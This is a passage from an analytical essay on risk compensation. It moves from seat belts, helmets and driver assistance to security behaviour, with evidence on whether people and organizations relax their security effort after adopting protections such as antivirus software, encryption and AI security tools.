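Wearing a seat belt reduces a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40 to 50%. In *Experimental test of risk compensation* (1988), Streff and Geller tested whether it also changes how people drive. They had people drive a go-kart around an oval track in two phases of 15 trials. Some began with a belt and some without, and half of each group switched for the second phase. Streff reports in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* that there was no difference between belted and unbelted people. But those who put on a belt after driving without one went faster than people who did not switch or who took a belt off.

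Geller argues in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that only comparisons of the same people before and after can test the theory directly, because the theory concerns a change in how safe someone feels. That seems right, although a go-kart track is less dangerous than a public road. A Dutch study on a real motorway also supports the theory. Janssen recruited drivers who did not normally wear seat belts and had some of them wear one over a 105-kilometre route. Those drivers sped up, and a follow-up found that new wearers still drove faster and closer to the car in front.

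By contrast, observers who compared Newfoundland with Nova Scotia saw no such change in speeds or following distances after Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory. Evans puts the offset share for belt laws at no more than about a tenth. He thinks drivers may even become slightly more careful, because fastening a belt reminds them that they could crash.

Death counts are consistent with a somewhat larger effect. Evans and Graham (not the Evans cited above) studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, of whom 750 are car occupants, 150 pedestrians, 80 motorcyclists and 20 cyclists. Changes of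 that size would mean 60 fewer deaths inside cars and about 19 more outside them, so the offset share would be just under a third. It is unclear whether belted drivers caused the increase. Harvey and Durbin found a similar pattern after Britain's 1983 law and declined to rule out other causes.

Cohen and Einav (2003) estimated the effects of seat belt laws by comparing American states that introduced them at different times. They found that the laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belts changed how people drove. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that a 2024 update with 22 more years of data gave consistent results. They consider this design much more reliable than crash tests or police reports because it includes trips without a crash.

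Maheshri and Winston nevertheless see a large offset in the same literature. Studies of crashes suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while comparisons across states suggest about 10%. They attribute the difference to drivers' behaviour and to belt wearers being more cautious people. But a belt law changes only some drivers' belt use. If belts reduce a wearer's risk by 45% and a law raises use from 50% to 75%, deaths should fall by about 15% even if everybody drives as before. They should fall by less if the people who still refuse to wear a belt are the most dangerous drivers. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different quantities but do not think this can explain the contrast, although it could explain much of it.

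Bicycle helmets offer a similar test. In a 2019 systematic review, Esmaeilikia and colleagues found that most studies did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. In the best-known study that did support it, Gamble and Walker gave 80 adults either a helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly to hold a camera, and asked them to inflate a balloon on a computer screen without bursting it. Those in helmets inflated it more. On real roads the effects look smaller and less consistent. A French trial with 587 participants found that men rode 2.4 km/h faster with a helmet, while women rode no faster. In Norway, habitual helmet users slowed down when they took their helmets off, but people who did not normally wear one rode no differently with it on. Losing familiar protection may therefore change behaviour more than gaining new protection does, which is the reverse of what happened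 on the go-kart track.

### When the car does some of the driving

Unlike brakes and seat belts, adaptive cruise control takes over part of the driving. This early form of partial automation holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. It can affect safety in two ways that are easy to confuse, because drivers may choose to go faster when they feel protected or may stop watching the road closely.

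Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis found risk compensation in a 1998 simulator study: people drove faster and followed more closely when using adaptive cruise control. Stanton and colleagues found that drivers chose the same speeds and gaps with the system as without it, yet 4 of the 12 hit the car in front when the experimenters made the system fail. Measuring speed alone would have missed this effect. Nilsson found that drivers using the system reacted too late to a stationary queue, which it could not detect, although they knew its limits. On a test track, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers to respond when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. The drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often when using the system. Such lapses are called automation complacency, and they need not involve a decision to take more risk.

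Neither effect necessarily cancels the benefit. In a 2025 study, Maheshri, Winston and a third author compared otherwise identical cars whose trim levels received driver-assistance features at different times. They report that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. This is a net result from real roads, so it already includes any speeding or inattention the features caused.

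### Why some protection changes behaviour and some doesn't

The largest offsets come from equipment that drivers can feel working. In an experiment by Evans and Robert Herman, people in a stationary car decided when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching one. Better acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps, an offset of 74%. By contrast, Evans knows of no case in which drivers responded measurably to a safety change they could not see, such as steel beams inside car doors.

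Many researchers expect drivers to compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that makes them less harmful. Drivers notice better brakes every day but may never see their airbag. The Oslo data fit this idea, since the taxi drivers seemed to respond more to brakes than to airbags. However, Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard and found that injury claims rose, relative to other cars, for 16 of them. Electronic stability control doesn't fit the idea either. It helps prevent skids, so drivers might be expected to compensate for it, yet Vaa (2013) describes evidence that it reduces almost every type of accident. One possible reason is that it steps in only when the car begins to slide, so drivers rarely feel it. If so, compensation depends on how often people experience the protection, and whether equipment prevents crashes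 matters mainly because such equipment tends to be more noticeable.

People can also respond to protection that does not exist. A study in the early 1970s compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. Even after allowing for the greater number of people using the painted crossings, a pedestrian was about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful. The pedestrians were like a company that overrates its security tool, and the offset share in this case is well above one.

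It may also matter whether people choose a precaution or have it forced on them, though the evidence is thinner. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who worked towards a safety target. All of them met it, but those who had chosen it themselves also began using their belts and turn signals more. Garza and colleagues also report that people who wore masks outdoors early in the pandemic, where no rule required it, kept a greater distance from others. This is weak evidence of cause, because cautious people both wear masks and keep their distance. The delivery drivers are better evidence, and Janssen's reluctant belt wearers, who drove faster, fit the same idea. However, drivers in Newfoundland did not take more risks when belts became compulsory, which does not fit.

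### Hedlund's conditions, applied to AI security tools

In a lecture published in 2000, the American safety researcher James Hedlund reviewed this evidence and proposed four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the protection, it must affect them, they must have a reason to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. If any condition is missing, he expects little or no compensation. The conditions concern individuals at risk of injury, so applying them to AI security tools is an inference.

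AI security tools vary in how visible they are, and some people see more of a tool than others. At Tarn Freight, the invented haulier, analysts see the triage tool's verdicts all day. The accounts clerk sees nothing of it and, on this condition, should keep ringing suppliers as before. The chief executive's announcement changes that by making the tool visible to 800 people without showing them what it does, much like fresh paint to pedestrians. Even without an announcement, employees can see an email filter at work if it posts a notice each time it holds back a message, but most won't notice a tool that quietly isolates infected laptops until it isolates their own.

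People compensate for a visible tool only if it also changes their work or their sense of danger. The triage tool does both for Tarn's analysts. An email filter may affect the clerk more than a triage tool could, because the clerk's inbox used to contain an obvious fraud every week and now seldom does. Elvik adds that people are more likely to relax if they had previously become more careful in response to the same danger. Employees who learned to distrust attachments therefore have caution to give up, unlike those who always clicked on everything.

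People have many reasons to take less care over security. Just as a driver who speeds arrives earlier, an engineer who puts off a patch avoids an evening's work and a service interruption, and a manager who leaves a post vacant saves a salary. Calling a supplier is a nuisance and usually brings no reward. Reporting a strange email takes only one click, so a better filter gives people hardly any reason to stop doing it, but most other precautions are tedious enough to meet Hedlund's third condition easily.

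Freedom to change varies more, and an organization can influence it directly. If Tarn's payment system blocks new bank details until a second employee confirms the call, the clerk cannot quietly drop the precaution. Automatic updates similarly remove the engineer's discretion. A rule can force analysts to open every alert the tool has closed, but it cannot make them think about it. Senior managers have the most freedom, because they decide how many people to employ and what those people do, above any minimum set by contracts or regulators.

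Together, the conditions predict that managers who set staffing and engineers with discretion over their own workload will compensate most. Employees who have never heard of the tool, or whose precautions are built into software, should compensate least. The conditions are less useful for predicting how the analysts will behave, because Hedlund's third condition requires a motive and attention can drift without one.

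### From one driver to a company

A driver chooses the speed, benefits from the time saved, and risks being hurt in a crash. A company divides the decisions, benefits, and risks among people who may never meet. The finance director saves money, the engineer has less work in the evening, and the security manager is held responsible for a breach. The taxi studies are the closest comparison, since a taxi company may choose the brakes while its drivers choose how to use them, but the Munich drivers still risked being injured themselves.

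Drivers also use their brakes many times a day, so they can learn within a week how quickly a car with new brakes stops. Tarn's managers get no such practice with serious attacks. They adjust to a brochure, a trial or a run of quiet months, so they could easily reduce effort by far more or far less than the tool justifies. Drivers usually compensated only partially, but they could feel what they had gained, so their record does not imply that compensation will also be partial when people lack that feedback.

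Companies also change more slowly than drivers, who can adjust their speed in seconds. A security budget may stay fixed for a year and a compliance rule for longer, so any drop in effort after a company buys a security tool comes later and may be smaller. The same slowness makes mistakes harder to undo. A driver who skids on a wet bend can take the next one more carefully, but a company that dismissed its analysts after buying an AI tool may need months to hire and train replacements once it discovers what the tool was missing.

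## Do people take more security risks when they feel protected?

Researchers have studied risk compensation much less in computer users than in drivers. *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour*, which is mainly a literature survey, calls the subject under-explored. The existing studies examine individuals, mostly using ordinary technology such as antivirus software. Several suggest that people relax when they feel protected, but there is no good evidence that this cancels the whole benefit of the protection.

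### An experiment on checking for intruders

People sometimes spend too much on security. In an experiment reported in *Investment in Information Security Measures* (Safi and Browne, 2015), nearly all participants paid for security even when the risk was so small that the best choice was to spend nothing. They also preferred to spend on prevention, although detection and response offered the same return. If managers behave the same way, some who cut back on other precautions after buying a good tool may be correcting earlier overspending.

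In 2023 the same two researchers published an experiment on what people do once they have extra protection. Participants monitored a system that intruders might already have entered. Each check cost them something, and so did every moment that an intrusion went unnoticed. The best time between checks is approximately

x = √(2αC1/C2)

where α is the average time between intrusions, C1 is the cost of one check and C2 is the cost of each second that an intrusion goes unnoticed. Checking every x seconds costs C1/x per second. An intrusion occurs every α seconds on average and lasts about x/2 seconds before the next check, so it costs about C2x/(2α) per second. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives the formula.

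In the experiment, intrusions occurred about every 30 seconds. The researchers set the penalties for checking and for undetected intrusions so that the best checking interval was also 30 seconds. By the formula, one check must then carry the same penalty as 15 seconds of undetected intrusion. They chose these numbers so that the intuitive answer, to check about as often as intrusions happen, would be correct. Participants still strayed from this interval and changed their checking pattern in response to recent intrusions, even though intrusions were random and a recent one did not help predict the next.

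Participants could also buy extra security, and monitoring got worse when security improved. The researchers call this risk compensation. The effect was significant but offset only part of the benefit of the added security.

Some of that drop may have been sensible. If the extra security halves the number of intrusions, α rises from 30 to 60 seconds and the best interval rises to about 42 seconds. Someone who keeps checking every 30 seconds cuts the damage from intrusions by 50%, while someone who switches to 42 seconds cuts it by 29%. That is an offset share of 41%, the same as Gordon and Loeb's first curve gives for a company that correctly judges a tool that stops half of all attacks. To lose the whole benefit, a participant would have to check only once a minute.

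People who calculated correctly could therefore also produce a significant but incomplete offset. The researchers were more interested in how checking patterns changed than in how accurately people found the best interval. Their experiment is good evidence that people respond to protection, but weaker evidence that they respond too much.

Other experiments compare behaviour more directly with the best response, and their results differ. Ben Yaakov, Wang and colleagues (2019) modelled how much a person should invest in a firewall, an intrusion detection system and cyber-insurance when the effectiveness of each depends partly on the others. In a later online experiment, *User detection of threats with different security measures* (Ben Yaakov, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), participants chose their security settings and classified events as malicious or harmless, but did not adjust their behaviour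 optimally to the settings they had chosen.

Meyer, Dembinsky and Raviv, in *Alerting about possible risks vs. blocking risky choices*, compared systems that warn users about danger with systems that block risky actions. Participants behaved roughly as a model of the best response predicted. People may do better with these systems than with a firewall because they can see a warning or a block when they decide, but have to estimate how much a firewall helps them.

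### Antivirus users

*The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) makes the strongest case for risk homeostasis outside the laboratory. It revises the theory to say that new security technology can make people less safe in the short run and has little or no effect in the long run, then tests four predictions in a survey of 1,072 people.

The first prediction was that people with commercial antivirus software would report more trouble than people without it, and users were in fact significantly more likely to say they had experienced a security incident in the past year. The second concerned email habits. Non-users who considered certain habits riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents, presumably because they avoided those habits, but a stronger sense of risk made no such difference among antivirus users. The third prediction was that the harm would fade, and it shrank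 by about 7 percentage points for each year of use. After five years, the relationship between sense of risk and the likelihood of reporting an incident was statistically indistinguishable between users and non-users.

The second result suggests that people who owned antivirus software knew which habits were dangerous but didn't avoid them, which would fit risk compensation. The other results have simpler explanations.

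A survey can count only the incidents that people know about, and antivirus software alerts people to incidents they might otherwise miss. Suppose 20 of 100 people without the software get a computer virus in a year, and 8 of them notice. Among 100 people with it, the software reduces infections to 12 and alerts 10 of those 12 people. The survey would show incidents among 10% of users and 8% of non-users, so the software would seem harmful even though it had prevented eight infections.

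People may also buy antivirus software because they have already had a security incident. Someone whose computer is infected in March and who buys the software in April will appear in a December survey as an antivirus user with an incident in the past year. Two years later, the same person probably still uses the software, but the infection is too old to report. This alone could make antivirus software look harmful at first and make the apparent harm fade over time, even if nobody became careless.

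Jardine corrected for both problems, and users still reported more incidents. However, the corrections are only as good as the survey questions, and the effect is suspiciously large. A decline of 7 points a year adds up to about 35 points over five years, and it is hard to believe that antivirus software made people careless enough to account for all of that. The lack of a difference after five years is also not much evidence that people return to a target level of risk, because software that did nothing would eventually produce the same result.

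Records from people's own machines would be better than their memories, because monitoring can pick up infections that owners never noticed and habits they would not admit to. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues collected such records by monitoring people's laptops for infections over time and tracking how the owners behaved. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, want to build on this design. To measure how much riskier behavior offsets protection, though, researchers would also need to vary the protection, or at least what people believe about it.

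Renaud and Warkentin doubt that antivirus software would cause much risk compensation, because it mostly works out of sight and Hedlund's first condition is that people must notice the protection. But people who pay for antivirus software know they have it, even if they rarely see it working.

### Trust in an employer's defences

Organizations usually choose their employees' security protection. Zhang, Reithel and Li (2009), in *Impact of perceived technical protection on security behaviors*, surveyed an industrial panel and received 176 usable responses. Respondents who thought their technical protection was strong reported weaker intentions to comply with security policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be risk compensation. Warkentin, Crossler and Malimage (2012) also proposed that feeling protected can encourage risky behaviour.

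Renaud and Warkentin offer another explanation for the survey result, which is that protection may change people's intentions by making them feel more in control. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found a direct negative effect as well as an indirect one through perceived control. A more serious weakness of the survey is that it measured intentions and beliefs in the same questionnaire. Someone who already dislikes the security policy may justify ignoring it by saying that the technology will take care of things.

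Risk compensation occurs only if protection makes people feel less at risk and that feeling makes them less careful. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for studying human factors in security, supports the first step by citing research suggesting that strong organizational security and plentiful specialist support can lead employees to perceive little risk. The second step is less certain. *Determinants of information security policy compliance* found no statistically significant relationship between how threatened employees felt and whether they intended to comply. It suggests that constant alarming messages wear people out until they ignore the warnings. Where this has happened, a tool that makes employees less afraid may not change their behaviour much.

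People also take risks because somebody else will pay. Renaud and Warkentin describe a study by Ruoti and colleagues in which people were more willing to use credit cards online because banks would refund fraudulent charges. They treat this as a possible case of risk homeostasis, but it is closer to moral hazard, since the bank bears the loss. The added risk may also be worthwhile, because customers can use online shops they would otherwise avoid.

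### Fatigue, forgetting and fading caution

*Risk homeostasis and security fatigue* (2023) found adjustments in behaviour and signs of security fatigue (weariness with constant security demands) in interviews with 12 data specialists at a large financial services company. The paper concludes that risk homeostasis is relevant to security. Twelve interviews can give examples of people adjusting to risk, but they cannot show how common this is or whether risk returns to a fixed level.

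Fatigue could also explain some of the carelessness that looks like risk compensation. The University at Albany's *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* reports that, among nearly 300 full-time US employees surveyed, those who disengaged had often complied before constant demands wore them down. Fatigue was most likely when security requirements interfered with people's main jobs. Timing could in principle separate the two explanations, since compensation should follow news of better protection and fatigue should follow new demands. But a new tool may bring both, such as one that stops more attacks and also asks employees to confirm every login.

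People may also put off precautions for other reasons. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues had participants operate a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials each. Participants lost 10 points when they updated, but updating removed the risk of a security failure that would make them lose 100. The best strategy was to update at the first opportunity. When updates were sometimes free, many participants behaved as if they planned to wait for a free one and then forgot. An engineer at Tarn Freight who patches late after the AI tool arrives may likewise be waiting for a quiet evening.

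The same research found that telling people about automatic updates reduced manual updating. This resembles risk compensation, although it can be sensible to skip a manual update that will soon happen automatically. The effect disappeared as participants gained experience, so a short experiment on a new tool could overstate how much people relax in the long run.

A recent field experiment also found a temporary effect, but in the opposite direction. In *An Organizational Field Experiment on Phishing and Cybersecurity Risk Homeostasis Theory*, Hobbensiefken, Balk and colleagues (2025) studied 400 employees of a large organization, varying who received training and who received regular reports of phishing incidents. The reports made employees less susceptible to phishing at first, but the effect diminished over time. Phishing-specific training helped, general security training had no immediate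 effect, and combining training with reports brought no significant improvement.

Risk homeostasis could explain why the reports stopped working. Employees may have become more careful when the danger seemed greater, then returned to their usual level of risk. Or they may have stopped reading the reports. The experiment also did not vary technical protection, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a company buys a better filter. If the groups were the same size, each had only about 100 people, a small sample for detecting a modest difference in how often people fall for phishing.

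If risk homeostasis holds, people should also become more careful after they have been harmed. Renaud and Warkentin cite work by Creese and colleagues, who detected no change after people had experienced a breach.

### Why the effect is hard to prove

Renaud and Warkentin conclude that nobody has produced compelling evidence for risk homeostasis in safety or security. They also think no experiment that is both realistic and ethical could isolate it.

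One reason is that participants in a laboratory have little to lose. In a study by Egelman and Schechter, people ignored security warnings on a researcher's laptop because, they said, their own devices would not be harmed. Researchers could make the danger real by asking volunteers to do something risky on their own laptops, with and without malware protection, but an ethics board would normally forbid it. Participants could stand to lose money instead, but Renaud and Warkentin think the sums needed would exceed most academic budgets. People playing for money may also be trying to win rather than to keep risk at a comfortable level.

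Another difficulty is that people have to be able to judge risk to keep it at a target, and hardly anyone knows how likely their laptop is to be attacked this year. This is a strong objection to risk homeostasis but a much weaker one to risk compensation, which requires only that people feel better protected. Renaud and Warkentin themselves note that Streff and Geller's go-kart drivers responded to a change they could feel, whether or not they judged the risk correctly.

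Even when behaviour changes, the reason may be unclear. People get used to danger, and they also take more risks when they feel in control. Security professionals talk about "good" and "bad" passwords, so people may also change their behaviour to look good. An employee who becomes more careful after a training course may be doing so to please the security team.

No study so far avoids all these difficulties. The monitoring experiment comes closest to overcoming the difficulty about knowledge of risk, because the researchers set the rate of intrusions, but participants were not protecting their own data. Jardine's respondents faced real attacks, but he could not observe their behaviour or assign them antivirus software. Hobbensiefken and colleagues studied real employees at work, but varied their information about attacks rather than their protection.

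Renaud and Warkentin suggest comparing two similar organizations, one with its own mail server and one that uses Google's, which they consider better at detecting phishing. Employees at the second would hear that their server is better, and researchers would count successful attacks at both. They acknowledge that comparable organizations would be hard to find. The count would also depend on both the filter's quality and the employees' behaviour, so it could not separate the two.

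Suppose two organizations each receive 1,000 phishing messages. The first has an ordinary filter that lets through 100, and employees click on 10 of them. The second has a better filter that lets through 20, and employees click on 4. The second organization is safer, although its employees click on 20% of the phishing messages that reach them instead of 10%. At a 10% click rate, they would have clicked on only 2, and the better filter would have prevented 8 clicks instead of 6. The higher click rate therefore offset 2 of the 8, an offset share of a quarter. Even this offset might not be due to carelessness, because the messages that get past a better filter are probably more convincing.

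### Who chooses to be protected

Comparisons between people with and without protection are especially unreliable when people choose whether to have it. Suppose a company has 100 careful employees, who verify 90% of unusual payment requests, and 100 careless ones, who verify 50%. It offers everyone an optional security tool, which 80 of the careful employees and 20 of the careless ones install. Each user's verification rate then falls by 10 percentage points. Users now verify 72% of requests and non-users 58%, so someone comparing the two groups could conclude that the tool makes employees more careful, even though every user became less careful after installing it.

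Careless employees may instead be more likely than careful ones to install the tool. If 20 careful employees and 80 careless ones install it and nobody changes their behaviour, users verify 58% of requests and non-users 82%, which would look like strong risk compensation. This is plausible when people buy protection because they intend to visit dangerous websites or know that they are careless.

In the monitoring experiment, participants chose whether to buy security. The researchers expected this to make their estimate conservative because, in earlier research, people who voluntarily adopted safety measures tended to behave more cautiously. That is reasonable, but participants who found checking tedious might have bought security so they could do less of it.

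Following the same people before and after they adopt a tool rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation. The comparison can still mislead if they adopt the tool just after a scare, when they are unusually careful and would probably have relaxed anyway. Random assignment solves both problems, and an employer could use it without leaving anyone unprotected. The employer could give all employees the same email filter, tell a randomly chosen half how good it is, and send everyone the same simulated phishing messages. If the employees who were told clicked more often, the difference would be due to what they believed about their protection.

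## Do organizations cut security effort after buying protection?

Companies rarely let outsiders see how long they take to patch a server or how many closed alerts they recheck, so researchers have mostly compared how much protection each organization has with how many breaches or attacks it reports. These comparisons can show whether protection helps on balance, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone put less effort into security after getting it.

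### Hospitals that adopted encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key or password can read it. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008 to find out whether encryption prevents such losses. An annual industry survey recorded which hospitals used encryption, and volunteers at the Open Security Foundation gathered reports of breaches from news stories and state records. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicized breach.

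Hospitals with encryption had more breaches than hospitals without it, with a gap of 1.2 percentage points after controlling only for state and year. The gap shrank to 0.4 points when Miller and Tucker also controlled for each hospital's size, finances and other computer systems. Much of the original gap therefore arose because large, computerized hospitals have more data to lose and more reason to encrypt it.

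Other differences between the hospitals might explain the rest. To account for them, Miller and Tucker needed an instrument, something that pushed hospitals towards encryption but didn't otherwise affect their breaches. They used state laws that require organizations to tell people when their data goes missing, because some of these laws exempt encrypted data. After such laws passed, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% to 52% in states with the exemption and from 50% to 54% in states without it. Using this instrument, they estimated that encryption raised the yearly chance of a publicized breach by 1.5 percentage points. This is a very large effect, because about half the hospitals used encryption over the period, which implies a breach rate of roughly 2.7% with encryption and 1.2% without.

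Miller and Tucker suggest that employees may take less care of a laptop if they think nobody else can read what is on it. Hospitals that feel safe from outsiders may also neglect to control which of their own staff can open records. In one of their examples, a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's car in Detroit. It held the details of 28,400 patients. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

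They call this explanation speculative, and they had no data on how anyone handled equipment or passwords. The types of breach partly support it. In the simpler comparison, encryption was associated with more lost equipment and more insider fraud, but not with more theft. Carelessness might explain the lost equipment, but it should also lead to more thefts, such as of laptops left in cars. In the estimates that use the state laws, only the increase in fraud is statistically significant. The data set is also small, with about 325 breaches, including about 64 frauds.

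Other explanations are possible. A hospital that starts to encrypt may also start to keep a list of its laptops and notice when one disappears. It may let staff take records home for the first time, which would lead to more losses even if they were as careful as before. Miller and Tucker also point out that hospitals which encrypt to satisfy a law may do it badly. The survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data was encrypted.

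The legal exception could also have changed behaviour directly. It spares a hospital the cost and embarrassment of notifying patients, so once it took effect, a hospital that had encrypted its data years earlier would have less to fear from losing a laptop. If the hospital took less care as a result, that would be closer to moral hazard than to risk compensation. It would also undermine the instrument, which is valid only if the exception affects breaches only by persuading hospitals to encrypt. Differences in reporting probably don't explain the result. Hospitals that need not notify anyone should appear in the news less often, and the estimate was still 1.2 points after Miller and Tucker removed 39 cases found through official state databases.

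Miller and Tucker counted publicized losses, not the harm that followed, and they think it very likely that encryption limits harm when someone steals data. If encryption makes a lost laptop unreadable, taking somewhat less care of it could be efficient substitution. This doesn't apply to fraud, because encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the password. The study is good evidence that encryption did not prevent publicized losses, but only weak evidence that carelessness was the reason.

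### Why well-protected firms report more attacks

A survey of Israeli firms showed a similar pattern at first. Israel's cyber directorate and statistics bureau ran it in 2020 and 2021. The law required firms to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 that received the survey did. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew of a government cyber defence guide published in 2017. Of these, 46% had handled an attack in the previous year.

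The survey listed 20 precautions, and Gandal and colleagues picked out six basic ones: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and using only software its maker still supports. Firms with all six were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident than otherwise similar firms without them.

Precautions can be correlated with more incidents even if they work well. Firms often buy protection after an attack, as some antivirus users do, and firms that attract attackers have more reason to protect themselves. A firm with few precautions may also fail to notice attacks. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of American hospitals by Angst and colleagues, who found that those investing more in security had more breaches. The timing of the investment seems to matter a good deal. Kwon and Johnson separated investments made before a breach from those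 made afterwards, and found that hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to suffer a later breach.

The Israeli survey did not record when firms took their precautions. Gandal and colleagues used firms' reports of having fully implemented the 2017 guide as an instrument. Firms that had done so probably took their precautions well before the year for which the survey counted incidents. They were about 15 percentage points more likely than other firms to have all six precautions and an estimated 6 points less likely to report an incident. If the precautions account for that whole difference, having all six reduces the chance of an incident by about 6/15, or roughly 38 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. For the firms at greatest risk, the estimated chance falls from 80% to 42%.

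An early draft, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), had an even larger figure. It estimated that four basic precautions (strong passwords, updates, malware detection and backups) cut the chance of an incident from 69% to 21% for large firms with high revenue but no significant Internet presence. Backups are an odd choice because they limit the damage from an attack but do not make one less likely. The published version leaves them out of its basic set and no longer reports those percentages.

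The published estimate is also uncertain (p = 0.09) and relies on a strong assumption. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation of the guide as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt the listed precautions. But vigilant firms probably also train their staff better and read their alerts more carefully. Because the method divides by 0.15, if these habits reduce incidents by one percentage point, the estimate overstates the effect of the precautions by about 6.5 points. Gandal and colleagues expect an error in the other direction, since some firms may have followed the guide because they had been attacked.

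It is also unclear how many of the incidents were successful attacks. In the survey, firms reported whether they had to "handle" an attack, a term that covered both breaches and failed attempts that occupied the security team. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show how much firms relaxed, because it combines the direct effect of the precautions with any change in firms' behaviour. Suppose the six precautions would have cut the chance of an incident by 50 points if everyone had stayed equally careful. If the chance actually fell by 38 points, reduced care offset 24% of the benefit. If the precautions would have cut it by only 38 points with behaviour unchanged, the offset was zero. Gandal and colleagues did not measure what the precautions would achieve with behaviour unchanged, so the offset could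 be 24%, zero or some other amount. If their estimate is roughly right, however, it rules out a complete offset.

Among surveyed firms that had all six precautions, 65% of those that had not fully implemented the guide reported an incident, compared with 47% of those that had. Gandal and colleagues explain the gap by timing, since firms in the first group may have adopted their precautions after an attack. The gap is also consistent with some relaxation, in which those firms bought the protection and then paid little attention to security.

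The Israeli and hospital results conflict less than they seem to. The Israeli estimate covers a bundle of precautions at firms that took a guide of more than 140 pages seriously, and such firms may be the least likely to cut security effort. The hospital estimate covers a single product that some hospitals adopted because a law rewarded them for it. A company that buys an AI tool to save labour could behave like either group.

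### When a company hires someone else to watch

Many organizations hire a managed security provider to watch their networks, but the result also depends on what the client does. At Tarn Freight, a fictional haulage company, the provider could spot an intruder within minutes and still fail if nobody at Tarn answered the phone.

Neither a client nor its security provider can easily see how hard the other is working, so both can slacken. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that the usual contract, in which the provider refunds some money after a breach, cannot solve this problem.

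Suppose a breach costs Tarn $10 million and the provider must refund $4 million of it. Tarn then loses $6 million and the provider loses $4 million. A larger refund would make the provider more careful and Tarn less so. Each would have to lose $10 million to have the full incentive to prevent a breach, but a refund only moves money from one to the other. The paper's solution is a contract that covers several clients. Because another client can receive some of the money, Tarn and the provider can both lose heavily from the same breach.

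Other contracts might also help. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* uses the legal idea of negligence to design contracts that can, in theory, restore the best level of effort on both sides. For Tarn, the provider's liability might depend on whether each side had met an agreed standard of care. That would require records of what each side had done, and something like attention is hard to record.

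According to *Outsourcing Information Security*, paying one provider both to prevent and to detect breaches significantly weakens its incentive to detect them, because finding an intruder reveals that its prevention failed. Hiring separate firms for the two jobs reduces this problem but creates new conflicts of interest.

These results are theoretical, and there seems to be no field study of how much clients or providers actually cut their effort. The same reasoning applies to AI tools whose vendors pay clients if the tool fails, and insurers face a similar problem. Without a promised payment, clients keep their incentive to protect themselves, but the vendor has less reason to improve the tool.

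### Thirteen firms with a powerful AI model

No study appears to have measured an organization's security effort before and after it adopted an AI security tool. The closest is probably *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which measures results rather than effort.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of them, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using it. The firms with access had each been disclosing about 29 flaws a month in their own products. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws a month per firm. The increase was about 40%, and less certain, when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China over a shorter period.

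Mosk found no sign that these firms fixed flaws more slowly, as one might expect if they had treated the model as a substitute for their own work. For flaws reported through one large outside programme, the results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Fixing twice as many flaws at the same speed probably took more work, unless AI also did much of the fixing. This resembles the case in which a tool makes effort more worthwhile because somebody has to follow up on what it finds.

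However, Mosk could observe only flaws that firms had disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, so a large backlog may have been building up that Mosk could not see. The firms also sell software that much of the world depends on, and customers and rivals were watching them closely. A haulier with four analysts does not face the same pressure to act on what its tool finds.

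Mosk did find a change in effort among independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and earn rewards for reporting them. Those who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, though part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and were just as likely to remain active. This looks like sensible reallocation, since they moved to code that a powerful model was not already searching. Outsiders' reports of flaws in the 13 firms' code still roughly tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers.

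### Budgets, hiring and layoffs

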